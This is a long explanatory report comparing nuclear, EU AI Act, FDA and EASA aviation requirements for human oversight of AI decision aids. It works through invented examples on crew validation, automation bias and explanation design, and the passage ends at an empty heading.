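The scenarios include normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. Some make a quiet shift suddenly busy, and others deliberately provoke errors to see whether the crew recovers. Applicants must not rely too heavily on events that are easy to simulate, sure to end well or familiar from textbooks. One of the NRC's examples of a difficult diagnosis is a broken steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have also failed. Without the monitors, the crew lacks the clearest sign of the leak, and the remaining changes in pressure and water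 level could have other causes. A crew would especially want an AI's opinion here, but would also have less evidence to check it against.

Testers measure what happens to the plant, how quickly and accurately the crew performs its tasks, and what errors and omissions the crew makes. They also measure situation awareness, workload and the effort of finding the right display. The applicant specifies beforehand which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result. If crews miss a pass/fail criterion, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted.

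For credited actions, the crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. In the invented example with AI, the average could be no more than 19 minutes and every crew would have to finish in under 20. Four crews with times of 16, 17, 18 and 21 minutes would have an acceptable average of 18, but the slowest crew would exceed its limit. The applicant would then have to change the design or the operating strategy and repeat the analysis and the test. If no manual strategy works, the NRC suggests considering automation.

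After approval, the owner has to monitor whether operators can still perform the credited actions, but the NRC does not expect the owner to repeat the full validation periodically.

### Few crews and few scenarios

A validation with a handful of crews is weak statistical evidence. If n crews attempt a scenario independently and all succeed, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

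p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If six crews all succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is still 39%. Lowering it to 5% would require 59 crews, all succeeding. For credited actions at an existing plant, the NRC wants every crew to take part, so the owner has at least tested all the people concerned. But those crews might perform differently at another time or in an untested scenario.

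One question at a February 2015 workshop in Charlotte, North Carolina, was what "reasonable confidence" in a control room should mean. The papers appear in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Proceedings of the Expert Workshop on Human Factors Validation* (2021). The answer has to draw on more than the number of crews that passed. Completion times help, because six crews that each finish ten minutes early are more reassuring than six that finish with seconds to spare. Testers can also compare different measures of the same thing, such as a questionnaire on situation awareness and an observer's rating.

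Another reply is to start testing earlier. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory describe how to verify and validate a control room throughout its design, and *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* proposes using repeated evaluations of prototypes as evidence in a safety case. Early tests find problems while they are still cheap to fix. But they leave fewer operators for the final validation, because people who have evaluated a prototype should not take part in it.

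Students are much easier to recruit than licensed operators. *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three NRC-backed experiments, one with 71 students and two with expert operators (18 in the first, 30 in the second). The students worked on simplified versions of control room tasks. They shared one scenario with the first group of experts, in which participants checked instruments, watched for changes and operated controls. These tasks can show whether a display is hard to use, but they reveal little about whether a crew would recognise a wrong diagnosis, because that depends on knowing how a reactor behaves.

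### What regulators say about AI

American regulators have mostly concluded that their existing rules can accommodate AI. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in a report published in October 2024, and found them generally sufficient, with some areas that might need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering among the gaps. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the agency was nevertheless looking at more specific requirements. (Since an executive order in September 2026, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.)

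A new licensing rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, became final in 2026. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), psychologists at the NRC, explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* that the rule distinguishes between plants that can deal with an accident without their operators and plants that need operators to act. The depth of the human factors work depends partly on this distinction. Bad advice should matter less in the first kind of plant, unless it leads operators to interfere with a system that would have worked without them. Morrow and Hughes Green add that the NRC is studying autonomous operation and updating its guidance on changes to important human actions.

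An international exercise run by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency looked at AI that monitors a plant in real time. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants developed a use case and a mock safety case, and met in Toronto in the autumn of 2025. An exercise like this can expose gaps in an argument before a real application arrives, but it cannot establish how often licensed crews would catch a wrong diagnosis. (Researchers have studied a related question in a simulated chemical plant, where people received AI advice during alarm overload.)

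*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) makes the fullest argument about control rooms. Bye is chief scientist of the Halden Human-Technology-Organization Project in Norway, which studies how people operate nuclear plants. He later rejected the premise of a March 2026 NRC conference session, *Me, Myself, and AI*, that AI redefines operational boundaries. Bye argues that engineers should first define where and how a system will operate, and then set requirements according to the risk. He also argues that AI should not enter the control loop without human oversight. The control loop is the people and equipment that directly affect the plant in real time.

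### When the errors are hard to list

Bye holds that the requirements for validating a system should stay the same whatever technology it uses. This is persuasive for crew performance, because a simulator test measures what people and equipment achieve together. The crew has to isolate the right steam generator in time whether the advice comes from a language model, a simpler program or a colleague.

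The margin calculation is harder to apply to AI aids. It depends on identifying credible operator errors, which the NRC defines as those that are plausible given operating experience and an analysis of human reliability. A new AI aid has little operating experience. In its 2023 AI plan, the NRC described AI as able to "go beyond defined results and scenarios", which suggests why analysts may struggle to list its mistakes. A wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation is less obvious than a blank display, which is easy to include in a test, and it may lead the crew into an error that the analysts did not consider.

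Bye distinguishes machine-learning programs from language models. Machine-learning programs can, to some extent, be tested to confirm that they give the same output for the same input, as ordinary software does. Language models can invent false answers, and Bye notes that being right 94% of the time is far from enough in an industry that works with failure rates of around one in a million. If such an aid were wrong in 6% of cases and the crew were the only safeguard, the crew would have to catch all but about one in 60,000 of the wrong answers to reach a one-in-a-million failure rate. No validation with real crews could demonstrate this, so the overall safety claim would have to rest on something else, such as conventional shutdown systems that work even if the crew and the AI are both wrong.

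Bye also suggests confining an AI to limited inputs and outputs. This would make its errors easier to list, even if nobody could list their causes. An aid that can only choose from 20 faults has 380 ways to mistake one fault for another (20 × 19). Analysts could rank these mistakes by danger and by how long a crew would take to recover, then run the worst ones in the simulator. They couldn't list the errors of an aid that writes free text in this way, because it could name the right fault and still recommend closing the wrong valve.

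Validation would then have to include deliberately wrong advice, a method that researchers have used with nurses and an early-warning system. Bye also suggests a more radical "wild idea", in which an aid in regular use mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators active. This could be useful training in a simulator, but in a working control room the bad advice might arrive during a real accident.

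The NRC wants a new validation reviewed when a modification could change operators' tasks or degrade their performance. An AI update could degrade performance without visibly changing the screen, if the AI made fewer errors but the remaining ones were harder to spot. Owners could hardly bring every crew into the simulator for each monthly release, so they would probably have to keep the version their crews had tested.

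## The EU AI Act and US medical software rules: the power to check and override

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand, disregard and stop them. US law exempts software that advises clinicians from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the software meets three other conditions. Neither set of rules specifies how often an operator must catch an error. Both therefore require less than the US nuclear regulator, which expects applicants to choose pass/fail criteria and test real crews against them.

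### The powers in Article 14

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hospital's sepsis alert, the provider would be the software company and the deployer the hospital. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

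The article then lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, using any available interpretation tools. In any situation, they must be free not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

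Some of these powers are more useful in some jobs than in others. A nurse can disregard a recommendation to give fluids, but cannot reverse it once the fluid is in the patient's bloodstream. A stop button is clearly useful on a machine that moves, but stopping a system that only issues warnings leaves staff without warnings about their other patients, which may not be a safe state.

The clause on automation bias requires only awareness. A provider might try to satisfy it with a general warning in the manual, which is a poor remedy.

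Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as by matching faces from a camera). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

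The word "separately" matters because knowing the first checker's verdict can make the second more likely to confirm a false match. Suppose each checker, working alone, wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the second checker knows the first one's verdict and therefore confirms 60% of the false matches that the first let through, both confirm 12%. A double check also rejects more true matches. If each checker independently rejects 10% of them, the pair rejects 19%.

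### What the deployer owes the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because an override button is of little use to someone whose manager forbids them to press it. The article does not define "necessary", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no minimum training time or staffing level that an inspector could cite against a hospital that decided two hours' training was enough, or that one nurse could oversee an alert while caring for a dozen patients.

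Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs might show how often nurses override an alert, but a hospital would have to follow up the patients to find out how often the nurses were right. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

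The EU weakened a related duty on AI literacy in 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they must support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

### Dates, guidelines and draft standards

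Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and aviation equipment, they will apply from 2 August 2028. White & Case describes the delay as time for businesses to understand and implement standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished.

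The guidelines published so far, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. The Commission released the draft on 19 May, and the final version was due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission will add guidelines on how to comply.

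Technical standards could supply more of the detail. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains that European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards, which companies may use to show that they comply with the Act. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October.

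The draft covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open, including the reaction timeframe, overload, and cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time. It distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also treats awareness of automation bias and testing for it as separate subjects. Such testing could give companies a reason to measure what overseers do, provided that the final standard requires realistic errors and a pass mark. ISO/IEC is also preparing a separate international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

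### When US software escapes device regulation

In December 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision aids for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without directing it, and registered nurses count as health professionals. Finally, it must enable the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

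To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and which inputs it needs. They should describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, in enough detail for professionals to judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or corrupted data. FDA also wants developers to put the most useful information first to avoid overloading the reader.

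One of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the clinician has enough time to assess its recommendations. The software still fails the fourth criterion because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, the independence of the training and test data, or the main reasons for each recommendation, so the clinician cannot tell why it reached its conclusion about a particular patient.

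In the transcript of an online town hall in March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials say a language model could pass if it sufficiently enables professionals to review the basis for its recommendations. That may be hard to establish, because a language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A professional who checked only the explanation would not have reviewed the real basis.

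### Time-critical decisions and the January 2026 revision

FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. It adds that automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared, and that this bias increases when they must act urgently. It cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper for the effect of urgency.

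Under FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, time-critical software failed the third criterion, which concerns supporting a professional's judgement. The National Law Review reported at the time that software giving a risk score for a specific disease also failed it. On 6 January 2026, FDA moved time pressure to the fourth criterion but left a reference to it under the third. The National Law Review suggested this might be an oversight, and FDA removed the reference in a corrected version on 29 January.

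The January revision also relaxed enforcement of the third criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails it, but FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Time-critical software does not qualify for this exception because it also fails the fourth criterion. For example, FDA will not enforce the rules against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

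The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA's overall approach to time-critical decisions has not changed, and notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". At the town hall, FDA officials said that some software could warn of harm within 24 hours and still meet the fourth criterion. They added that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

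The comparison that nuclear engineers make would give "time-critical" a clearer meaning. A decision would be time-critical if reviewing the recommendation and acting on it took longer than the time available. Suppose a nurse has 20 minutes, and needs 12 to review a recommendation and five to act. That leaves three minutes to spare, but if another patient needs five minutes of the nurse's time, the decision becomes time-critical. Developers would therefore have to state how long the review takes and what workload they assumed.

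### A sepsis warning under both sets of rules

A program might read vital signs and laboratory results from a patient's record, warn an emergency nurse that the patient probably has sepsis, and recommend intravenous fluids. If the patient has a dialysis catheter, as Adam Hart's patient did, a large volume of fluid could be dangerous.

In the United States, this program is a medical device. FDA uses almost the same example, an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis, and finds that it fails the third and fourth criteria. The developer could not rely on the leniency for single recommendations, because the nurse has too little time to review the warning. A less urgent program might escape regulation. FDA allows this, for instance, for software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids, if it also meets the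 fourth criterion.

The classification brings the software under FDA's oversight but does not give the nurse the power to refuse, which still depends on the hospital and on professional rules. Reviewing the basis for a warning also may not reveal what is wrong with the treatment. If the program does not use dialysis status, even a perfect explanation of its reasoning would not mention the catheter. FDA's recommendation to show what information the software lacks could help here if the screen showed that nobody had recorded the patient's kidney function.

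In the EU, the program would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed an independent assessment before sale. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* describes this route. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, so the program might fall under Annex III if a hospital used its warnings to decide whom to treat first. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that triage tools that qualify as medical devices must comply with both the medical device rules and the AI Act.

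The provider would then have to explain the program's limits and let the overseer disregard the warning. The hospital would have to choose the overseer. If it chose the nurse, it could hardly claim to have given them the necessary authority while a charge nurse could order them to follow the warning. If it chose a physician, the nurse at the bedside might have no power under Article 26. Authority to disregard a warning also does not include authority to prescribe another treatment.

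The table compares the two sets of rules, using the parts of a human performance requirement.

| Part | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | FDA's fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Role and experience | Overseers with the necessary competence and training | Health professionals able to understand the basis for the recommendation |
| Task and conditions | Understand, monitor and interpret the system | Review the recommendation independently |
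| Workload | "Necessary support", with no limit on other tasks | No limit on other tasks, but the information should not overload the user |
| Time | No figure | No figure, but time-critical uses fail |
| Authority | Disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system | None granted |
| Measure | None | None |
| Threshold | None | None |
| Test | None specified | Usability testing in some cases, with no specified method |

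FDA regulates the software when a nurse has too little time to check it, but the AI Act still requires effective oversight of an urgent warning. The provider has to work out how a person could exercise that oversight.

### Whether a duty of oversight catches errors

Critics argue that legislators have put too much faith in human oversight. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Walter says that people treat oversight as a panacea but do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot always tell how a model reached its result. Clinicians miss AI failures, as an experiment with a faulty heart-sound classifier illustrates.

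*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the automation conundrum, which is that more capable systems are harder to supervise. The essay claims that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. Article 14 does name automation bias, but the criticism that it doesn't seriously address these problems is fairer, since awareness alone may do little for a nurse who has seen 200 correct warnings in a row.

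The wording of the duty also makes it easy to confuse compliance with performance. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers must be able to override decisions "when necessary". An inspector can quickly confirm that an override button exists, but finding out whether people press it when necessary requires a test in which the system gives some wrong advice.

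Suppose two hospitals use the same sepsis program, which is wrong in 100 out of 1,000 warnings. Nurses at the first hospital override 80 of the wrong warnings and nurses at the second override 20, so the second hospital follows four times as many wrong warnings. An inspector could still find the same interface, training certificates and written override policy at both hospitals.

Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator or court could decide that catching 20% of errors is not effective. But without a threshold, it might have to make that decision after patients had been harmed. It would also have to work out whether the provider's design or the hospital's staffing was at fault.

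Defenders of the Act reply that a law covering recruiters, border guards and nurses cannot set one threshold for them all. Even the Effective Altruism Forum essay says such a law has to be general. In *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE expects European standards to turn the legal duties into engineering and governance measures. The 2026 amendments also allow the Commission to limit the Act's application where a sector's own law contains equivalent requirements for AI. Aviation already has more detailed draft requirements, which fit explanations to the user's expertise and available time.

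This is a good reason to leave the number out of the Act, but the Act could still require each provider to state what share of errors overseers should catch and to test representative users against that figure in realistic conditions. Deployers could then check whether their own staff meet it. The nuclear regulator's guidance already works in much the same way.

FDA has less excuse for the gap because it deals with a single sector and could set expectations for particular clinical tasks. At the town hall, its officials said they had no specific recommendations on what usability testing would show that professionals can review a recommendation independently. If they doubt that a developer's software meets the fourth criterion, they may ask for such evidence. Otherwise, software that meets all four criteria can reach clinicians without FDA examining how often clinicians catch its errors.

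## Draft European aviation rules: fitting explanations to expertise and time

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft, equipment and operations, wants designers of AI aids to fit explanations to the people who read them. A trainee may need more detail than an expert, and neither can read much in 20 seconds. The AI Act and FDA's guidance also call for people to understand what an aid recommends, but EASA has worked out in more detail how an explanation should vary with the user and the situation.

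EASA published these ideas in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper mostly lists numbered objectives for the "applicant", the company seeking approval for a system. EASA followed it with draft specifications in November 2025 and a proposed third issue in June 2026. None of these documents is binding. The objectives below are numbered and worded as in the 2024 paper, so a company applying now should check them against the later texts.

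### Levels of authority

EASA classifies an AI system by how the system and its user divide the work and the authority.

| Level | Division of authority | Example from EASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The AI improves what the user perceives, and the user decides | A cockpit display that detects nearby traffic better |
| 1B: assistance | The AI helps the user choose, and the user decides | An assistant that proposes a route or a diversion |
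| 2A: cooperation | The AI carries out tasks assigned to it in advance, and the user can veto its actions | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing |
| 2B: collaboration | The AI and the user pursue a shared goal and can change who does what | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot |
| 3A: more autonomous | The AI acts by itself, and the user steps in only when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones |
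| 3B: fully autonomous | The AI acts and there is no user | A flight or an airspace sector with nobody in control |

At Level 1A, EASA expects the work to stay much the same and asks for no new kind of explanation. From Level 1B to 3A, users need explanations to decide, to cooperate or to know when to step in, but at Level 3B there is no user to read them.

The levels describe who has formal authority over a decision, which can differ from who or what really influences it. A controller using a Level 1B aid makes every decision, but may simply follow the aid's recommendations when there is no time to form an opinion. On a busy morning, the result could be the same as with the runway assistant mentioned earlier, a Level 2A system that puts its new order into effect if the controller does not respond.

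Existing rules also protect pilots better than controllers. European certification rules require flight decks that help crews avoid errors and manage those they make. The air traffic management rules have no equivalent requirement for equipment design, so EASA refers designers to methods from research programmes. Even the flight deck guidance treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict, which may be one reason the AI objectives include no pass mark.

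### What an explanation is for

Under EXP-10, the applicant determines what explanation each output relevant to the user's task needs. EXP-11 calls for explanations to be clear and unambiguous. Under EXP-12, the recipient must be able to use an explanation to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate.

EXP-12 comes closest to a human performance requirement, because a tester could count how often people with an explanation told sound advice from unsound. EASA does not ask for that count. It suggests things that an explanation might contain:

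- the goal of the recommendation
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- its usual way of reasoning, including the weight it gives each factor
- the features of the present situation that it took into account
- any trade-off between cost, risk and operational needs
- the sources of its data

Sources matter in a cockpit because two pilots may be reading weather information from different places.

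EXP-17 requires the explanation to be valid, but EASA suggests no method for showing that it is. This is a serious gap, because a persuasive explanation may not reflect how the system reached its result.

The last two objectives in the group depend on the system monitoring itself. EASA wants it to estimate its confidence in each output and to detect when conditions fall outside the range it was designed for. EXP-18 requires training and instructions on how to handle the resulting warnings. Under EXP-19, users must receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action. For example, a camera-based landing aid might warn the crew that it cannot work reliably in the fog ahead. That could be more useful than an explanation of how it found the runway, because the crew would know when to stop relying on the aid.

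### How much detail, and when

EXP-13 requires the applicant to set the level of abstraction, EASA's term for the amount of detail in an explanation, according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system. A novice may need advice or detailed information to follow a proposal that an experienced user understands immediately. Explanations should be concise in urgent situations and can be more detailed in quiet ones. EASA acknowledges that a long explanation takes attention away from the work, while a terse one may not be enough for the user to understand the advice.

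Under EXP-14, users can adjust the level of detail in explanations if the system has that capability. Designers can also set a default level, or let the system adapt it to the context within limits they set beforehand.

EXP-15 concerns when an explanation becomes available, and EXP-16 entitles users to request one or ask for more detail. Users also learn in training how a system works, which lets them interpret its behaviour later without reading anything. EASA calls this knowledge "latent explainability". During operations, users should hear beforehand about any action that affects what they are doing. For instance, the crew need to know before an AI lowers the landing gear, because the aircraft will fly differently. The system can explain longer-term strategy while carrying it out, and other explanations can wait until afterwards.

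EASA's advice on urgent situations is not entirely consistent. Under EXP-13, EASA calls for a short explanation, but under EXP-15 and EXP-16 it states that users in a time-critical situation do not need a real-time explanation and would not benefit from one. If users receive the explanation only afterwards, they cannot use it to assess the advice as EXP-12 intends. The FDA treats the same shortage of time as a reason to regulate the software.

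EASA's position is defensible for an aid like TCAS, which pilots obey without an explanation. An applicant who wants to postpone explanations should have to show, as TCAS's designers had to, that following the aid is safer than relying on the user's judgement.

### One conflict, two controllers

Suppose an air traffic controller is handling two airliners, A and B, both at 35,000 feet and due to pass two nautical miles apart. Controllers commonly keep aircraft at that altitude at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. An AI aid recommends that A descend to 34,000 feet. Because the aid only advises, it is a Level 1B system.

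The advice is wrong because the aid calculated it as if a third aircraft, C, would stay at 33,000 feet. The controller has just cleared C by radio to climb to 34,000 feet but has not yet entered the clearance in the computer.

A detailed explanation for a trainee might read: "A and B will pass two miles apart. Descending A provides 1,000 feet of separation. Turning B would add 14 miles to its route. This advice assumes C stays at 33,000 feet." An experienced controller might see only the last sentence. The table gives invented times for each.

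| Step | Trainee (seconds) | Experienced controller (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the advice | 4 | 4 |
| Read the explanation | 20 | 4 |
| Check it against the traffic and recent clearances | 40 | 12 |
| Give the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it | 10 | 10 |
| **Time required** | **74** | **30** |

With two minutes to act, the trainee and the experienced controller can both check the advice. The trainee then has 46 seconds left and the experienced controller has 90, which they may need to choose a different solution or answer other aircraft.

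With 20 seconds, neither controller can complete the check. Reading the advice and giving the instruction take 14 seconds, which leaves six. The experienced controller could read the short explanation in four seconds and might remember C's clearance in the other two. The trainee could also read the short explanation, but might not connect it with something said on the radio a minute earlier.

EASA does not specify in EXP-13 whether a trainee's inexperience, which calls for more detail, should outweigh urgency, which calls for less. No length of explanation solves this problem. Giving the advice earlier, when the trainee still had two minutes, would help more. A trainee who handles live traffic also works beside an instructor who can take over, so the requirement for the 20-second case could apply to the instructor instead. The instructor would then have to see the advice at the same time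 as the trainee.

The most useful sentence for both people is the one stating the assumption about C, because only that gives either of them a chance to notice the error. The extra miles that B would fly may help a trainee learn why the aid recommends one solution. Expertise may therefore be a better guide to how much surrounding detail to show than to which facts to leave out.

A requirement based on this example could set four thresholds. Experienced controllers might have to reject 90% of such faulty advice when they have two minutes and 70% when they have 20 seconds. Trainees might have to reject 80% when they have two minutes and hand over to the instructor every time when they have 20 seconds. Testers would need to measure each combination of expertise and time, because a good average could hide the fact that trainees accepted almost all the faulty advice when time was short.

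### What experiments show about time and format

Experiments only partly support the idea that urgency makes people defer to an AI. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct initial estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make them more severe, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong figures.

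A test that counted only right and wrong answers would have missed that effect. For the controller in the example, a severe error might be descending A directly into C's path, and a mild one an unnecessary but safe turn. However, making an estimate on a web page is very different from working at a busy radar screen, and 28 people are too few to settle whether urgency changes how often experts defer.

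*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds helped most, so a format that works well in an unhurried trial may be wrong for an emergency. People who tended to over-rely on the AI, following its advice even when it was wrong, also used the assistance differently from those who did not. This supports EASA's view that one explanation will not suit everybody, but designers can't infer over-reliance from a job title or years of service.

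The format of an explanation matters mainly because of the effort it saves. In five studies, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports that people's reliance on wrong answers depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much they stood to gain. The researchers conclude that explanations often fail because they do not make the AI's answers much easier to check. For a controller, highlighting C on the radar display might therefore work better than a sentence about it, because the controller can look straight at the aircraft.

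Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A trainee who receives four sentences might take the length as a sign of quality. If so, the detail that EXP-13 allows for novices could make them more likely to accept the mistake.

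None of these experiments tested controllers who had 20 seconds to separate real aircraft. But they suggest that before claiming to have met EXP-13, a designer should measure how often the intended users catch wrong advice with each version of the explanation at each time limit.

### When trusted aids explain less

EASA suggests that people who trust a system might accept a less detailed explanation, while those with little trust might ask for more detail. This is a plausible description of behaviour, but using it as a design rule is risky because the people most inclined to accept wrong advice would get the least help noticing it.

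Trust also grows for reasons largely unrelated to whether the next recommendation is right. EASA's list of influences on trust includes a run of good experiences and whether the result matches what the user expected. If a controller's expectation is mistaken, an aid that gives the same wrong answer could therefore gain the controller's trust.

Suppose controllers receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are sound. With a full explanation, they decide correctly on 96% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones, which makes 86 errors. After a year of good experience, they choose the shortest explanation setting. They now decide correctly on 98% of the sound recommendations, because they hesitate less, but on only 30% of the unsound ones, which makes 88 errors. Accuracy has hardly changed, from 91.4% to 91.2%, but they now accept 70 unsound recommendations instead of 50.

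A supervisor who looked only at overall accuracy, or at the controllers' satisfaction with their settings, would find no reason to intervene. But the change is a bad one if some of the unsound recommendations put two aircraft on a collision course.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) warned that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. But a user's trust in the system is still a poor basis for deciding how much that user needs to know.

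The system's confidence in its output would be a better one. EASA already wants systems to measure this confidence, so an aid could show more when its confidence is lower, whatever the user's settings. It could also keep some information, such as the assumption about C, permanently on screen. Users could then remove tedious explanations without removing the one that might stop them. Showing more at low confidence would not help with errors the system makes with high confidence, which might well include C's missing clearance.

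### When the aid questions the user

Most of the explanation objectives concern a person checking an AI, but EASA's teaming objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, also cover the reverse. They apply mainly to collaboration at Level 2B, where the system and the user share a goal.

The system first needs its own representation of the situation (HF-01), which it uses to reinforce the user's situation awareness (HF-02) and to support shared situation awareness (HF-03). EASA wants users to be able to correct this representation. In the example, the controller could tell the aid that C is climbing, and the aid would withdraw its advice. But a controller who was mistaken about C's altitude could also replace correct data with incorrect data. A safer design would accept the correction but continue to show the conflicting radar data.

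HF-04 covers decisions that procedures require a second person to confirm. The system has to ask the user for this cross-check and leave them enough time to intervene. If one channel is busy, the request should come through another, such as a visual signal while the controller is listening to the radio.

Under HF-05, the system should recognise when a user is following a poor strategy in a complex situation and argue for a better one. People under stress can fixate on one solution. The system might compare the alternatives by time, workload or distance flown. It must also be able to deal with a refusal. HF-08 extends this to proposing alternatives and supporting them with reasons.

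HF-06 covers abnormal situations, in which the system should identify the problem, its cause, a way to resolve it and the consequences. For example, an AI that gives clearances by voice should detect when a failed transmitter stops aircraft from receiving them. If the remedy is to switch the AI off, the controller needs to know what information will be lost.

Under objective HF-07, EASA wants the system to detect poor decisions in urgent situations and alert the user with enough time to act. The clues could include the phase of flight, how fast the user works the controls, or stress in the user's voice. EASA adds that a decision should be judged by the information available to the person who made it.

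In the conflict example, a controller who remembers C's clearance rejects the advice and turns B instead. The system's data still show C at 33,000 feet, so the system may wrongly classify the turn as a poor decision and issue an alert. The controller would then have to reject the same mistake again, with even less time. A test of HF-07 should therefore include cases in which the person is right and the system is wrong, and measure how often people abandon a correct decision because of the alert.

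HF-09 allows the user and the system to redistribute tasks as they work. A pilot could hand over radio communication for the rest of the flight, or ask the system to perform one check during a busy moment. This could reduce workload, but a crew that repeatedly reassigns tasks has to remember who is doing what, and a changing allocation is harder to test than a fixed one.

### What the later drafts keep and change

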